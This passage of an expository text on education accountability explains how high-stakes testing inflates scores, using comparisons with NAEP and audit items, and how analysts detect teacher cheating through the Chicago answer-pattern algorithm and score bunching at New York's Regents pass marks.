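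An employer can also measure more of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely, which keeps workers from trading quality for quantity. If the neglected task is hard to measure, the employer may be able to give it to someone else. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught higher-order thinking, the school could pay the first a strong bonus without drawing effort away from higher-order thinking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of job design, the best arrangement puts the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the hardest in another, even when the two workers are equally able.

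Another solution is to let the worker own the unmeasured result. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from fast-food chains, where franchise holders paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive. A franchise holder who neglects the restaurant's reputation reduces the future value of their own business, so strong rewards for current sales are less dangerous. Public services have no obvious equivalent. A teacher, for example, cannot own a share of what pupils will know ten years later.

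The models also imply that some inflation can be worth accepting, so finding it does not show that a scheme has failed. In the version with auditors, an authority that cared only about mastery would prefer a bonus of 10 to one of 5, even though the lower bonus yields perfectly accurate scores and the higher one doubles the apparent gain.

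## Comparing accountability tests with a second test

A bonus that leads teachers to teach more mathematics should raise scores on any reasonable mathematics test, but coaching for one exam may raise scores only on that exam. Researchers therefore compare gains on the accountability test, which has high stakes, with gains on a low-stakes test of the same subject, called the audit measure.

On each test, the recorded gain is what pupils have learned plus the change in that test's mean error. If the two tests have the same target, the learning cancels in the subtraction:

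gain on accountability test − gain on second test = change in accountability test's error − change in second test's error

The gain on the accountability test minus the gain on the second test equals score inflation if the second test's error has stayed the same. The second test need not be accurate, since a test that always understates pupils' knowledge by the same amount still gives the right gain. Most of these studies compare one year with another and have no control group, so they can estimate how much of a gain is error but not how much of the real learning the stakes produced.

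In the United States the second test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which Congress requires and which is given to samples of pupils across the country. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, describe the features that protect its scores from distortion. Trained administrators, not classroom teachers, give the test. Each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions, so the pool can cover much more of the subject than a single exam paper. Pupils and schools get no scores of their own, so teachers have little to gain from coaching.

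### A district that went back to its old test

An early study of this kind used commercial tests instead of NAEP. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, high-poverty urban district, which they left unnamed. Until 1986 the district used a multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published each school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 of the district's schools.

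The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national median for the seventh month of third grade, which is when the district tested.

| Year | Test | Median school's score in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, official | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, official, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, official | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

Scores fell in 1987 partly because Test B had more recent and harder national norms. By 1990, scores on Test B had returned to the old level, while scores on Test C had dropped by about four months of schooling. Better mathematics teaching would have raised scores on both tests. When the researchers rescored Test C against norms as recent as Test B's, the median school scored 3.7, exactly average, although its published result was six months above average. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test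 C than on Test B.

Comparisons of the same pupils on both tests gave similar results. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and at the 51st on Test C. Other pupils took a new test that covered the content of Test B in different formats, including open-ended questions. Because unfamiliar formats are harder for everyone, the researchers calibrated the new test against Test B in two other districts, one with low-stakes testing and one whose high-stakes test was not Test B. Even after this adjustment, pupils scored lower on the new test than on Test B, by 15 percentile points in mathematics and 7 in reading.

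Changes in the pupil population don't explain the fall on Test C, because the typical school's minority enrolment moved by less than 2 percentage points over the four years. The evidence of score inflation is weaker for reading. Reading scores on Test C also fell by four months, but in 1990 the median pupil had the same grade equivalent on both tests. The median school's reading score on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was hardly any gain to inflate.

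### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

Kentucky's testing programme of the 1990s, KIRIS, carried the rewards and sanctions for schools described earlier. Koretz and Sheila Barron compared its results with NAEP in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). Fourth-grade reading scores rose very fast on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but did not rise on NAEP. In mathematics, Kentucky's pupils improved about a quarter as much on NAEP as on KIRIS, and pupils in other states made similar gains on NAEP.

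In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky's teachers took a similar view of the early gains. They said that they had both changed their teaching broadly and prepared pupils specifically for the test, but they attributed the gains much more to preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

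Texas drew more attention because its gains were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Klein and colleagues measured gains in standard deviations to put the different tests on a common scale. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the country as a whole. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas improved more than the country did, with NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, but the gains on TAAS were larger still.

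The two tests also gave different results on inequality. On NAEP, the gap in fourth-grade reading between white and Black pupils in Texas was one standard deviation in 1998 and had grown slightly since 1994. On TAAS it was about half that size and shrinking. The TAAS gap may have narrowed because schools with many poor and minority pupils did more coaching. Some of the narrowing could also have occurred because the test was easy, since pupils who already get nearly everything right have little room to improve. That ceiling would have held down gains on TAAS, which would otherwise have exceeded NAEP gains by even more.

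Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after TAAS. Among individual pupils, TAAS mathematics scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on an open-ended mathematics test. Averaging scores within schools normally strengthens such correlations because it reduces noise, but the correlation between school averages was 0.02. The three other tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. If schools differed widely in how much they coached, their ranking on TAAS could be almost unrelated to their ranking on other tests. However, the 20 schools were a small, unrepresentative sample from one part of the state, and Klein and colleagues did not generalise from them.

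Chicago offers a better comparison because other cities can serve as a control group. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (working paper 2002, final version 2005), Jacob found that mathematics and reading scores rose after the city introduced an accountability policy, relative to both the city's earlier trend and other large cities in the region. Younger pupils made no similar gains on a separate, low-stakes state exam. After analysing individual questions, Jacob attributed the gains to skills specific to the accountability test and to greater effort by pupils.

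In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) then examined why Texas scores grew faster on TAAS than on NAEP. NAEP includes questions that pupils answer in their own words, and it allows calculators, rulers and other aids on many of its multiple-choice questions, but he found that these differences did not explain the gap. In fourth grade, the gap was explained by differences in the skills and question formats that each test emphasised, as the gains were concentrated in what TAAS emphasised. The same differences did not account for the eighth-grade gap, so something else was raising those scores.

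### Why predictable questions reward coaching

Texas wrote a new version of TAAS each year and then released the questions. But Klein and colleagues note that each version closely resembled the last in question types, terminology, graphics and content. A teacher with a few old tests could guess fairly well what the next one would contain.

Coaching raises scores more when the test is predictable. In the earlier model of a teacher who can either teach or raise scores, an hour of teaching added one point to the exam score and an hour of score-raising added three. Suppose the three points come from drilling one kind of question that appears every year. If examiners instead included that kind of question at random, with a one-in-four chance each year, an hour of drilling would add 0.75 points on average. Teaching would then raise scores more than drilling, and in the model no bonus, however large,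 would lead the teacher to drill.

Varying the questions enough to defeat coaching, however, makes it harder to tell whether a rise in scores reflects learning or easier questions. To compare scores across years, examiners need to know the relative difficulty of the papers, which they usually establish by repeating some questions and keeping the papers alike. NAEP can vary its questions more because it spreads a large pool of them over many pupils and does not have to give each pupil a comparable score.

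### State tests and NAEP since 2009

The studies of the 1990s examined places with striking gains, which may have had unusual amounts of score inflation. *Two Watches*, a working paper by Reardon, Ho and Min (2026), covers all 50 states and Washington DC from 2009 to 2024. It uses reading and mathematics scores in fourth and eighth grade, and leaves out 2019–22 because of the pandemic. States often change their tests, and scores from before and after a change can't be compared. That left 628 cases in which the same state, grade and subject had a usable two-year change on both the state test and NAEP.

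Their model treats each observed change as a sum of three parts:

observed change = average change on that test + the state's true departure from the average + noise

State test scores rose by an average of 0.046 standard deviations per two years, while NAEP scores fell by an average of 0.005. The average overstatement is the difference between these changes, 0.051 standard deviations per two years. Since 2015 it has been 0.047. The overstatement was similar across subjects and grades, though slightly larger in reading than in mathematics. It varied more between periods, from 0.009 in 2011–13 to 0.086 in 2013–15, but the 2013–15 figure is based on only 26 comparisons because most states were switching tests.

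An overstatement of 0.05 over two years is small. If it kept growing at that rate for ten years on the same test, it would reach 0.25, about the difference in third-grade reading between large and small classes in a well-known Tennessee study.

Earlier estimates were higher. Andrew Ho found an average gap of 0.08 per two years across 26 states in 2003–05, and Jacob found the same for four states in the 1990s. Reardon and colleagues describe their own figure, 0.05, as roughly half of this, although it is closer to 60%. Inflation may have slowed, since in theory it is fastest when a testing programme is new, and many were new in 2003. But the three estimates cover different states, which may explain part of the drop.

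NAEP is a poor guide to inflation in any single state. It tests about 1,750 pupils per state, grade and subject, so the sampling error in a two-year change is typically about 0.045 standard deviations, almost as large as the average gap. True differences account for 48% of the variation between states in NAEP changes over the whole period (a reliability of 0.48) and 45% since 2015, and the rest is noise. The average gap is still detectable because it is calculated over hundreds of comparisons.

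State tests cover nearly every pupil, so they have little sampling error. They do have linking error, which arises because examiners connect one year's scale to the next through a limited number of repeated questions. If those questions happen to be unusually easy for this year's pupils, the whole state appears to improve. States don't publish the size of this error, and the estimated correlation between the two tests' true changes depends heavily on it:

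correlation = covariance / √(variance of true NAEP changes × variance of true state-test changes)

Since 2015, the covariance between state-test and NAEP changes has been 0.0021, and the variance of true NAEP changes has been 0.00164. If state tests have no linking error, the variance of their true changes is 0.00789, and the correlation between true changes on the two tests is 0.58. If 0.004 of that variance is linking error, the variance of true state-test changes is 0.00388 and the correlation is 0.83.

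| Assumed variance of linking error | Reliability of state-test changes | Correlation with NAEP changes | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.047 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.047 |
| 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.047 |
| 0.005 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.047 |

The average overstatement is the same in every row, because errors that average zero across states do not alter a mean.

To find a plausible row, Reardon and colleagues measured how much score changes varied between grades in the same state, subject and years. The variance between grades was 0.0042 on state tests, while the true variance on NAEP was between 0.0004 and 0.0011. They attribute the difference, 0.003 to 0.004, to linking error, which implies a correlation between 0.74 and 0.83. One published estimate for a single state's test also implies a linking error variance of about 0.004. However, if coaching inflated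 scores more in some grades than in others, their estimate of linking error would include that unevenness, and the true correlation would be lower.

State tests exaggerate progress but still contain information about it. The model's estimates since 2015 imply that when a state's own test rises by 0.10 more than average, the best prediction of its true NAEP change is only about 0.026 above average. These predictions have a typical error of 0.033, compared with 0.047 for NAEP's own estimate. Combining the two tests reduces the error to 0.027. The predictions did less well in some periods that the researchers had held back when fitting the model.

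An earlier draft of the paper, from May 2026, put NAEP's reliability since 2015 at 0.38, compared with 0.45 in the current version. The two versions' estimates of average overstatement differ by no more than 0.006. The next data will come from the NAEP round that ended in March 2026. The National Assessment Governing Board's *General session minutes and committee reports* (2026) give early 2027 as the expected release date. They also mention bridge studies for a change in testing devices that could otherwise shift NAEP's own error.

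### Objections about content, effort and security

The subtraction at the start of this section assumed that both tests have the same target, but NAEP follows a national framework and state tests follow state standards. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues that it is unsurprising when pupils improve more on a test aligned with their state's curriculum. Koretz accepts part of this argument. He and Hamilton write in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains* (2003) that even meaningful gains will probably carry over only partly to another test, so a simple comparison is useful only when the gap is very large.

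Scores can rise more on a state's test than on NAEP without inflation if NAEP covers topics outside the state's syllabus. Suppose schools raise mastery of everything in the syllabus by 10 points, and 70% of NAEP's questions fall within it. With no inflation and no change on other topics, NAEP scores rise by 7 points. For this to explain Kentucky's mathematics results, only about a quarter of NAEP's questions could fall within the state's syllabus. That is hard to believe, because Kentucky designed its test partly around NAEP's frameworks.

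Modest differences in content could, however, produce the recent gap of 0.05. Reardon and colleagues say that it is consistent with both inflation and closer alignment of teaching to state tests. The alignment explanation is harder to reconcile with average NAEP scores, which did not rise at all. Teachers may have taken time from topics that only NAEP covers, so that losses on those topics cancelled gains on others. Whether to call this inflation depends on whether the evaluator's target includes those topics.

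Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, such as NAEP. If they hold back equally every year, their scores are too low but the gains are correct, which is why Klein and colleagues did not expect low effort to bias their comparison. A change in effort would bias it, and Jacob's Chicago results suggest that pupils did start trying harder on the accountability test. If so, the later accountability scores may reflect pupils' knowledge better than the earlier ones, but the gain still overstates what they have learned.

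The 1991 study included a direct check on effort. A few weeks after the official test, about 135 pupils took a parallel form of Test B, with different questions in the same style, and nothing depended on the result. Their median scores were within one academic month, or two percentile points, of their official ones. Koretz and colleagues acknowledge that practice from the first sitting could have hidden some loss of effort, but it would have had to hide a large loss to explain a 16-point drop on Test C. The result also suggests that pupils had not simply memorised particular questions, because their skill carried over to new questions in the style of Test B, though not to another publisher's test.

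Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, explains inflation differently. In the 1980s John Cannell, a physician, reported that almost every state claimed to be above the national average, a pattern named after Lake Wobegon, a fictional town where all the children are above average. According to Nonpartisan Education's *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research*, Cannell mainly blamed cheating, corruption and lax test security, and later researchers misrepresented his findings. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps argues that the evidence for blaming high stakes is thin, and points out that the central study concerns an unidentified district and unidentified tests.

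The complaint about anonymity is fair for the 1991 results, which nobody can check against the district's records, but Kentucky, Texas and the states in the later comparisons are named. Lax security also doesn't explain the parallel-form result well. If teachers had leaked questions or altered answer sheets, pupils should have done worse when the researchers gave them new questions.

High stakes give people a motive to cheat and poor security gives them the opportunity, so the two are not really rival causes. But Phelps's argument exposes a limit of the two-test design. If security had weakened for an unrelated reason, scores on the accountability test would also have risen more than NAEP scores, and an evaluator would wrongly blame the accountability policy. To show that the error responds to stakes, an evaluator needs a comparison in which stakes differ but security does not.

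### Learning and inflation together

Pupils may have learned something even when there is a gap between the two tests. To find out whether accountability improved learning, an evaluator can use NAEP as the outcome instead of the accountability test, with a suitable control group.

*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) uses scores on a second test, NAEP, to evaluate the 2002 federal law that required every state to test pupils annually and attach sanctions and rewards to schools' results. The law applied everywhere, so no state could serve as an untreated control. But some states already had similar policies, so the law changed less in those states. The paper compares how NAEP scores departed from their earlier trend in those states and in states where school accountability was new.

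By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations. It produced smaller gains in eighth-grade mathematics, mainly among lower-achieving pupils, and none in reading in either grade. The method assumes that nothing else after 2002 affected the two groups of states differently. An earlier study with a similar design had concluded that the law had no effect. Dee and Jacob reply that the earlier study used data only up to 2005, was less statistically precise, and misclassified several states that already had accountability policies.

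State test scores were also inflating in these years, by 0.08 standard deviations per two years in Ho's estimate for 2003–05. At that rate, state tests would have overstated progress by 0.20 standard deviations between 2002 and 2007. The estimates of learning and inflation cover different states and subjects, so they can't be combined to describe any one test, but they suggest that the two were of similar size in fourth-grade mathematics. NAEP showed no benefit from the law in reading, so a state that judged the law by its own reading test could have credited it with an improvement that was entirely error.

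### Audit items inside the test

NAEP can't show which schools have inflated scores, because it does not report results for individual schools. In 2010, Koretz and the psychometrician Anton Béguin proposed building an audit into accountability tests by adding questions that cover the same standards as the regular ones but avoid the features that recur from year to year. If the regular questions on Pythagoras' theorem always use triangles whose sides are all whole numbers, an audit question might give short sides of 4 and 5, so that the longest side is not a whole number. Different pupils would get different audit questions, so the exam could include many of them without becoming much longer.

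In a self-monitoring test, the same pupils answer regular questions and audit items on the same day and under the same state standards, so differences in effort or curriculum are much less likely to explain a gap between the two. Suppose that over three years the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 65% on regular questions and from 45% to 50% on audit items. Then 10 of the 15 points gained on regular questions did not carry over to the audit items. The audit items were harder to begin with, but this does not matter because the comparison is between gains.

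Koretz and other researchers tried audit items in three pilots on New York State's mathematics tests and found evidence of score inflation. The state's teachers had already had several years to adapt to the tests, so the pilots had no baseline from before the coaching. Without that baseline, a low score on an audit item may mean only that the item is hard. Differences between schools are easier to interpret because every school faces the same items. If two schools do equally well on regular questions but one does much worse on the audit items, the difficulty of the items can't explain the gap.

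## Signs of manipulation in answer sheets and score distributions

Second tests and audit items require pupils to answer extra questions, but an evaluator can detect some kinds of manipulation without them, by looking for patterns that are rare in honest results. For example, if a teacher fills in the same correct answers on twenty answer sheets, those sheets will be unusually similar. Unusually few scores will fall just below a pass mark if markers raise near-misses above it.

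An older method is to count erasures. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes a 1996 case at Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut. The company that scored its tests found up to five times as many erasures as at other schools in the district, and 89% of them replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Counting erasures requires the paper answer sheets, and investigators had mostly done it in schools they already suspected. Jacob and Levitt wanted to use electronic records to estimate how common cheating was across a whole city.

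### How the Chicago algorithm works

Every May, Chicago's elementary pupils took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. Before sending the answer sheets to the central office, school staff erased stray marks and darkened faint ones, which gave them a chance to change answers. The records held every answer that pupils in third to seventh grade gave between 1993 and 2000.

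One sign of cheating is a jump in scores that disappears. A cheating teacher's pupils gain a lot in one year, but they have not learned the material, so they gain little or fall back in the next. For each classroom and subject, Jacob and Levitt ranked the average gain from 0 (the smallest in that grade and year) to 1 (the largest). They ranked the same pupils' gain in the following year in the same way, and calculated

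SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

A class with a median gain in both years gets 0.5. A class whose gain is at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th next year gets 0.95² + 0.90², or about 1.71.

The other sign is an unusual pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt built a model that predicts how likely each pupil is to choose A, B, C or D on each question, given the pupil's background and scores in earlier and later years. Including later scores protects good teachers from false suspicion, because pupils who have really learned more will still do well the following year.

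The algorithm uses these probabilities to find the least likely block of identical answers in each classroom. Suppose six weak pupils each have a 30% chance of answering each of five hard questions correctly. If they work independently, the chance that all six get all five right is 0.3³⁰, or about 2 in 10 million billion. For six strong pupils with a 95% chance on each of five easy questions, it is 21%. The algorithm also measures how similar the pupils' answers are over the whole test, and whether the similarity is concentrated in a few questions, as it would be if a teacher had changed only those. Finally, it compares each pupil with others who had the same total score, to find classes whose pupils miss easy questions but get hard ones right. Jacob and Levitt ranked every classroom on all four measures and summed the squared ranks into a single number, ANSWERS.

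In one classroom suspected of cheating, more than half of the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive hard questions near the end of the test. The class gained 1.7 grade equivalents that year, compared with a city average of 0.9. The next year its average score fell. The few pupils who did not share these answers had ordinary gains in both years.

Some honest classrooms will also look odd on both signs by chance. To estimate how many, Jacob and Levitt used classrooms that were unlikely to include many cheats. Among those between the 50th and 75th percentiles on ANSWERS, 3.8% were in the city's top 5% on SCORE. Among those between the 50th and 75th percentiles on SCORE, 2.6% were in the top 5% on ANSWERS. The estimate is then

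cheating classrooms = N_both − N × 0.038 × 0.026,

where N is the number of classrooms and N_both is the number in the top 5% on both. In 10,000 honest classrooms, about 10 would be in the top 5% on both. The estimated number of cheating classrooms was far larger, at about 110 per 10,000 on each subject test.

These figures imply that roughly nine in ten of the classrooms in the top 5% on both measures had cheated. Loosening the cutoffs to the top 20% raises the estimate to 210 per 10,000, but about 256 honest classrooms would also qualify, so most flagged classrooms would be innocent.

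The test had one reading section and three mathematics sections. Depending on the cutoffs, between 3.4% and 5.6% of classrooms cheated on at least one section in a given year. Jacob and Levitt summarise this as at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms, or about 200 classrooms a year.

They call their estimate a minimum because the algorithm misses a lot of cheating. To measure how much it misses, they altered real answer sheets and counted how often the algorithm flagged the classroom. They also simulated an excellent teacher, whose pupils got as many extra questions right as on the altered sheets, but improved on the easiest questions they had been missing and kept 80% of the gain the next year.

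| Answers changed | Flagged: cheating in one block | Flagged: cheating on scattered questions | Flagged: excellent teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per pupil, a quarter of the class | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 6 per pupil, half of the class | 54% | 34% | 3% |
| 9 per pupil, the whole class | 89% | 91% | 37% |

The 37% applies only to teachers who raise a whole class by well over two grade equivalents in a year. About one in 1,000 Chicago classrooms gained that much.

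The estimate also assumes that honest classrooms follow the same pattern at the extremes as in the middle. That could be wrong if, for example, a teacher who spends months on fractions causes both a jump in scores and similar answers among pupils. Jacob and Levitt found little sign that the most suspicious questions in flagged classrooms were concentrated in one topic. They also shuffled pupils into imaginary classrooms, where the algorithm found no cheating. This second check is limited because shuffling removes the effects of shared teaching as well as those of cheating.

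The best evidence in the original data is that large gains faded more in classrooms with suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt sorted classrooms by suspicion using only their answers. Among the tenth of classrooms with the largest gains, those with below-average suspicion kept 81% of their excess gain the following year, while those in the most suspicious 1% kept 13%.

### Cheating rose where the stakes rose

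Cheating in Chicago's low-scoring classrooms rose when the city attached consequences to test scores. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading. From 1997 it also held back third- and sixth-graders who scored below a minimum. In classrooms with earlier results one standard deviation below average, each policy raised the rate of cheating on a subject test by about 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, a large increase compared with the overall rate of 1.1%. In classrooms one standard deviation above average, the rate did not change significantly. The average increase across all classrooms was small and, in most versions of the analysis, not statistically significant.

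This pattern is some evidence against Richard Phelps's argument that lax security, not high stakes, inflates scores. Strong and weak classrooms followed the same testing rules, but probation mainly threatened the weak ones, and cheating rose only there. Security mattered too. Third-grade teachers, who were allowed to give the test to their own pupils, were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in mixed-grade classrooms, where a teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers.

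The cheating induced by the new policies had a tiny effect on the city's average score. If the policies led an extra 0.5% of classrooms to cheat, and cheating raised scores in those classrooms by two grade equivalents (more than Jacob and Levitt observed), the city's average would rise by 0.01 grade equivalents, or about a tenth of a month's progress. Altered answer sheets can therefore account for little of the rise in Chicago's scores, which Jacob attributed to test-specific skills and greater effort.

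Cheating matters much more when officials use scores to single out classrooms. Of the 1% of classroom results with the largest gains, 21% came from classrooms whose answers were among the most suspicious 1%. A prize for the most improved classrooms would quite often have gone to classrooms where cheating had occurred.

### A retest under supervision

In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's public schools, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to choose classrooms for a supervised retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results. The budget allowed for at most 120 classrooms, and the city retested 117. Of these, 72 had suspicious answers, four had been reported in anonymous tips, and 17 had large gains but normal answers. Jacob and Levitt chose the other 24 at random from the remaining classrooms. They had to select classrooms before the following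 year's scores were available.

Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff from the central office gave a different version and closely guarded the answer sheets. Scores in the table are in the test's standard score units, and a typical pupil gains about 15 units a year.

| Classrooms | Number | Original gain in reading | Change on retest, reading | Change on retest, mathematics |
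|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusual gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not tested |
| Normal answers, large gains | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Random | 24 | 14.5 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) |

The two comparison groups make it unlikely that lower effort or luck explains the fall in the most suspicious classrooms' scores. Pupils knew that the retest did not count, so they may have tried less hard, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second attempt because luck contributed to the first. But the random classrooms lost only 2.3 points, and those with large gains and normal answers lost nothing in reading. If lower effort also lowered the most suspicious classrooms' reading scores by 2.3 points, the other 13.9 points of their fall were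 error in the original scores.

The retest also revealed very poor teaching in some classrooms. The classrooms with suspicious answers but no unusual gains had seemed to make normal progress in reading. On the retest, their gain since the previous year was only 7.8 points, about half the typical pupil's gain.

These results are mostly reassuring about false accusations. In reading, scores fell by at most seven points in classrooms with large gains and normal answers, but by more than that in over 80% of the most suspicious classrooms. In the rest, nearly a fifth, scores fell by no more than they might in an honest classroom. In mathematics the groups overlapped more, and the most suspicious classrooms still showed above-average progress on the retest. Jacob and Levitt think some of these were honest classrooms with good teachers. Without the following year's scores, the algorithm can't distinguish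 lasting gains from temporary ones, so it is more likely to flag a class that has truly improved.

The district therefore investigated further rather than treating the algorithm's output as proof. It examined erasures and visited the schools for the 29 classrooms where scores fell by more than a grade equivalent. According to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, it disciplined a substantial number of teachers and dismissed some of them.

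Jacob and Levitt also used the retest to find out which answer patterns were the best evidence of cheating. Classrooms in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong fell by almost 10 points more than otherwise similar classrooms. Those in the top 1% for identical blocks of answers fell by only 3 points more, even though identical blocks look like much stronger evidence of cheating.

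Jacob and Levitt describe the 17 classrooms with large gains and normal answer patterns as having good teachers. The retest rules out altered answer sheets in those classrooms, but not coaching, because it used another version of the same test. Tricks that work only on the Iowa test would have worked again.

### Bunching at a pass mark

When a particular score has consequences, the distribution of scores can show manipulation even if the evaluator has no record of individual answers. In a large population, the number of pupils normally changes smoothly from one score to the next. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and a smooth curve predicts 2% of pupils at each score from 60 to 65, but 1.2% get each score from 60 to 64 and 6% get exactly 65. The scores below the pass mark are then short by a total of 4% of all pupils, and the pass mark has an excess of the same size. Economists call the excess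 bunching and the shortfall missing mass.

Nobody can observe the curve that honest marking would have produced, so the evaluator has to estimate it. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, did this for New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to graduate from high school. They set aside the scores close to the pass marks, fitted a flexible curve (a sixth-degree polynomial) to the number of pupils at every other score, and used it to predict the numbers in the part they had left out. If F is the actual share of pupils at a score and F̂ is the predicted share, then

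share manipulated = ½ × [sum of (F̂ − F) below the pass mark + sum of (F − F̂) at or just above it].

If markers only move pupils from just below the pass mark to just above it, both sums measure the same thing, and averaging them reduces noise. In the example, each sum is 4%. Dee and colleagues also divide this average by the predicted share of pupils in the whole affected range. In the example, that range is scores of 60 to 65 and the predicted share is 12%, so the in-range rate is one third.

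Dee and colleagues took the range of affected scores from the marking rules, whereas an evaluator who chose it freely might pick one that exaggerates the gap. Teachers marked the exams in their own schools, and had to mark mathematics and science papers a second time if the score was between 60 and 64. In those subjects, they could usually add just enough points on open questions to reach exactly 65. In English, one extra point on an essay typically raised the final score by four, turning a 63 into a 67. As expected from these rules, the excess scores were at exactly 65 in mathematics and science, and spread over the scores just above 65 in English.

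Pupils could not have aimed for a 65, because only the markers had the charts for converting points into final scores. The state's tests for younger pupils also had important cutoffs, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores showed no bunching.

From 2004 to 2010, teachers manipulated about 5.7% of all core Regents exams and 43.9% of those with scores just below a proficiency cutoff. Dee and colleagues found manipulation throughout New York City's high schools, with no sizeable group of schools having a rate near zero.

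Teachers gave a second look to papers just below the pass mark but not to those just above it. Some may have felt that they were correcting mistakes, since marking an essay involves judgement and a 63 could easily have been a 65. But rechecking only the papers below the mark removes errors that harmed pupils and keeps errors that helped them, so the pass rate is too high even if every correction is defensible.

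### Which incentives moved the error in New York

Dee and colleagues expected that pressure on schools might explain the manipulation, and compared in-range rates where the pressure was lower and higher.

| Comparison | Lower pressure | Higher pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after federal and city accountability systems | 60.0% | 42.4% |
| Schools that met or missed federal targets the year before | 43.8% | 44.1% |
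| Schools that the city had graded A or B, and D or F | 42.1% | 43.4% |
| Schools without and with a staff bonus, assigned at random | 44.2% | 41.3% |

None of these comparisons suggests that accountability caused the manipulation. The last one involves a program much like the hypothetical bonus scheme used earlier. The city chose schools by lottery and paid them up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. False passes were common, but no more common in the bonus schools than in the others, so this kind of error would not have made the bonus look more effective than it was.

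The error shrank sharply when the marking rules changed. Newspapers reported the bunching in early 2011, and in May the state banned schools from re-marking papers that had just failed. Between June 2010 and June 2011, the in-range rate at the 65 mark fell from 62–73% to 13–17%. In June 2012, teachers from other schools marked the exams of about half the city's high schools at central sites. The rate fell to 0.4% at those schools, compared with 12.3% elsewhere. By 2013 all schools used central marking and the bunching had disappeared. Anyone who judged the city's teaching by its pass rates over this period would have mistaken the effect of more accurate marking for a decline in results.

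Manipulation also varied with the consequences for pupils. As the state phased out a basic diploma that required scores of only 55, bunching shrank at 55 but remained substantial at 65. Dee and colleagues doubt that teachers cared only about graduation, because the in-range rate was still 37.3% on optional exams in chemistry, physics and advanced mathematics. They suggest that teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. This explanation also fits the findings that rates differed between subjects within the same school and persisted more strongly over time where the same teachers had stayed.

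The findings from Chicago and New York are compatible. Changing a pupil's multiple-choice answers is clearly fraud, and few teachers may be willing to do it unless their school is under threat. Adding a point to an essay was much easier to justify, and the rules encouraged teachers to recheck scores. Many New York teachers therefore added points without any reward, so a bonus may have had little further effect.

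### Manipulation that these methods miss

If New York's teachers had added three points to every paper, the whole distribution would have moved to the right and stayed smooth, so there would be no bunching to detect. Dee and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure only the extra manipulation around a pass mark, and can't separate generally generous marking from real differences in knowledge. Bunching also doesn't reveal manipulation when a bonus depends on the average score, because teachers then have no particular score to aim for.

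The Chicago algorithm has a similar weakness. It ranks classrooms against one another and predicts each pupil's answers from those of similar pupils who took the same test. If most teachers in the city changed answers to the same questions, the altered answers would look normal and an honest class might stand out. Giving pupils extra time would also rarely produce answers unusual enough for the algorithm to detect.

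Jacob and Levitt deliberately left out one practice that seemed common. In some classrooms, nearly every answer sheet ended in a long string of Bs or alternating Bs and Cs, probably because the teacher had filled in the blanks. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so this could only raise scores, but a teacher could claim to have told pupils to guess that way. The algorithm may also have missed cheating in four classrooms that were the subject of anonymous tips. It would not have selected any of them, yet their reading scores fell by 6.8 points on the retest. Four classrooms are too few to show how often the algorithm misses cheating.

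Both methods can miss coaching entirely. Coached pupils write their own answers, and markers score them correctly, so the answer sheets and score distribution could show no signs of manipulation.

### When a false pass changes what happens next

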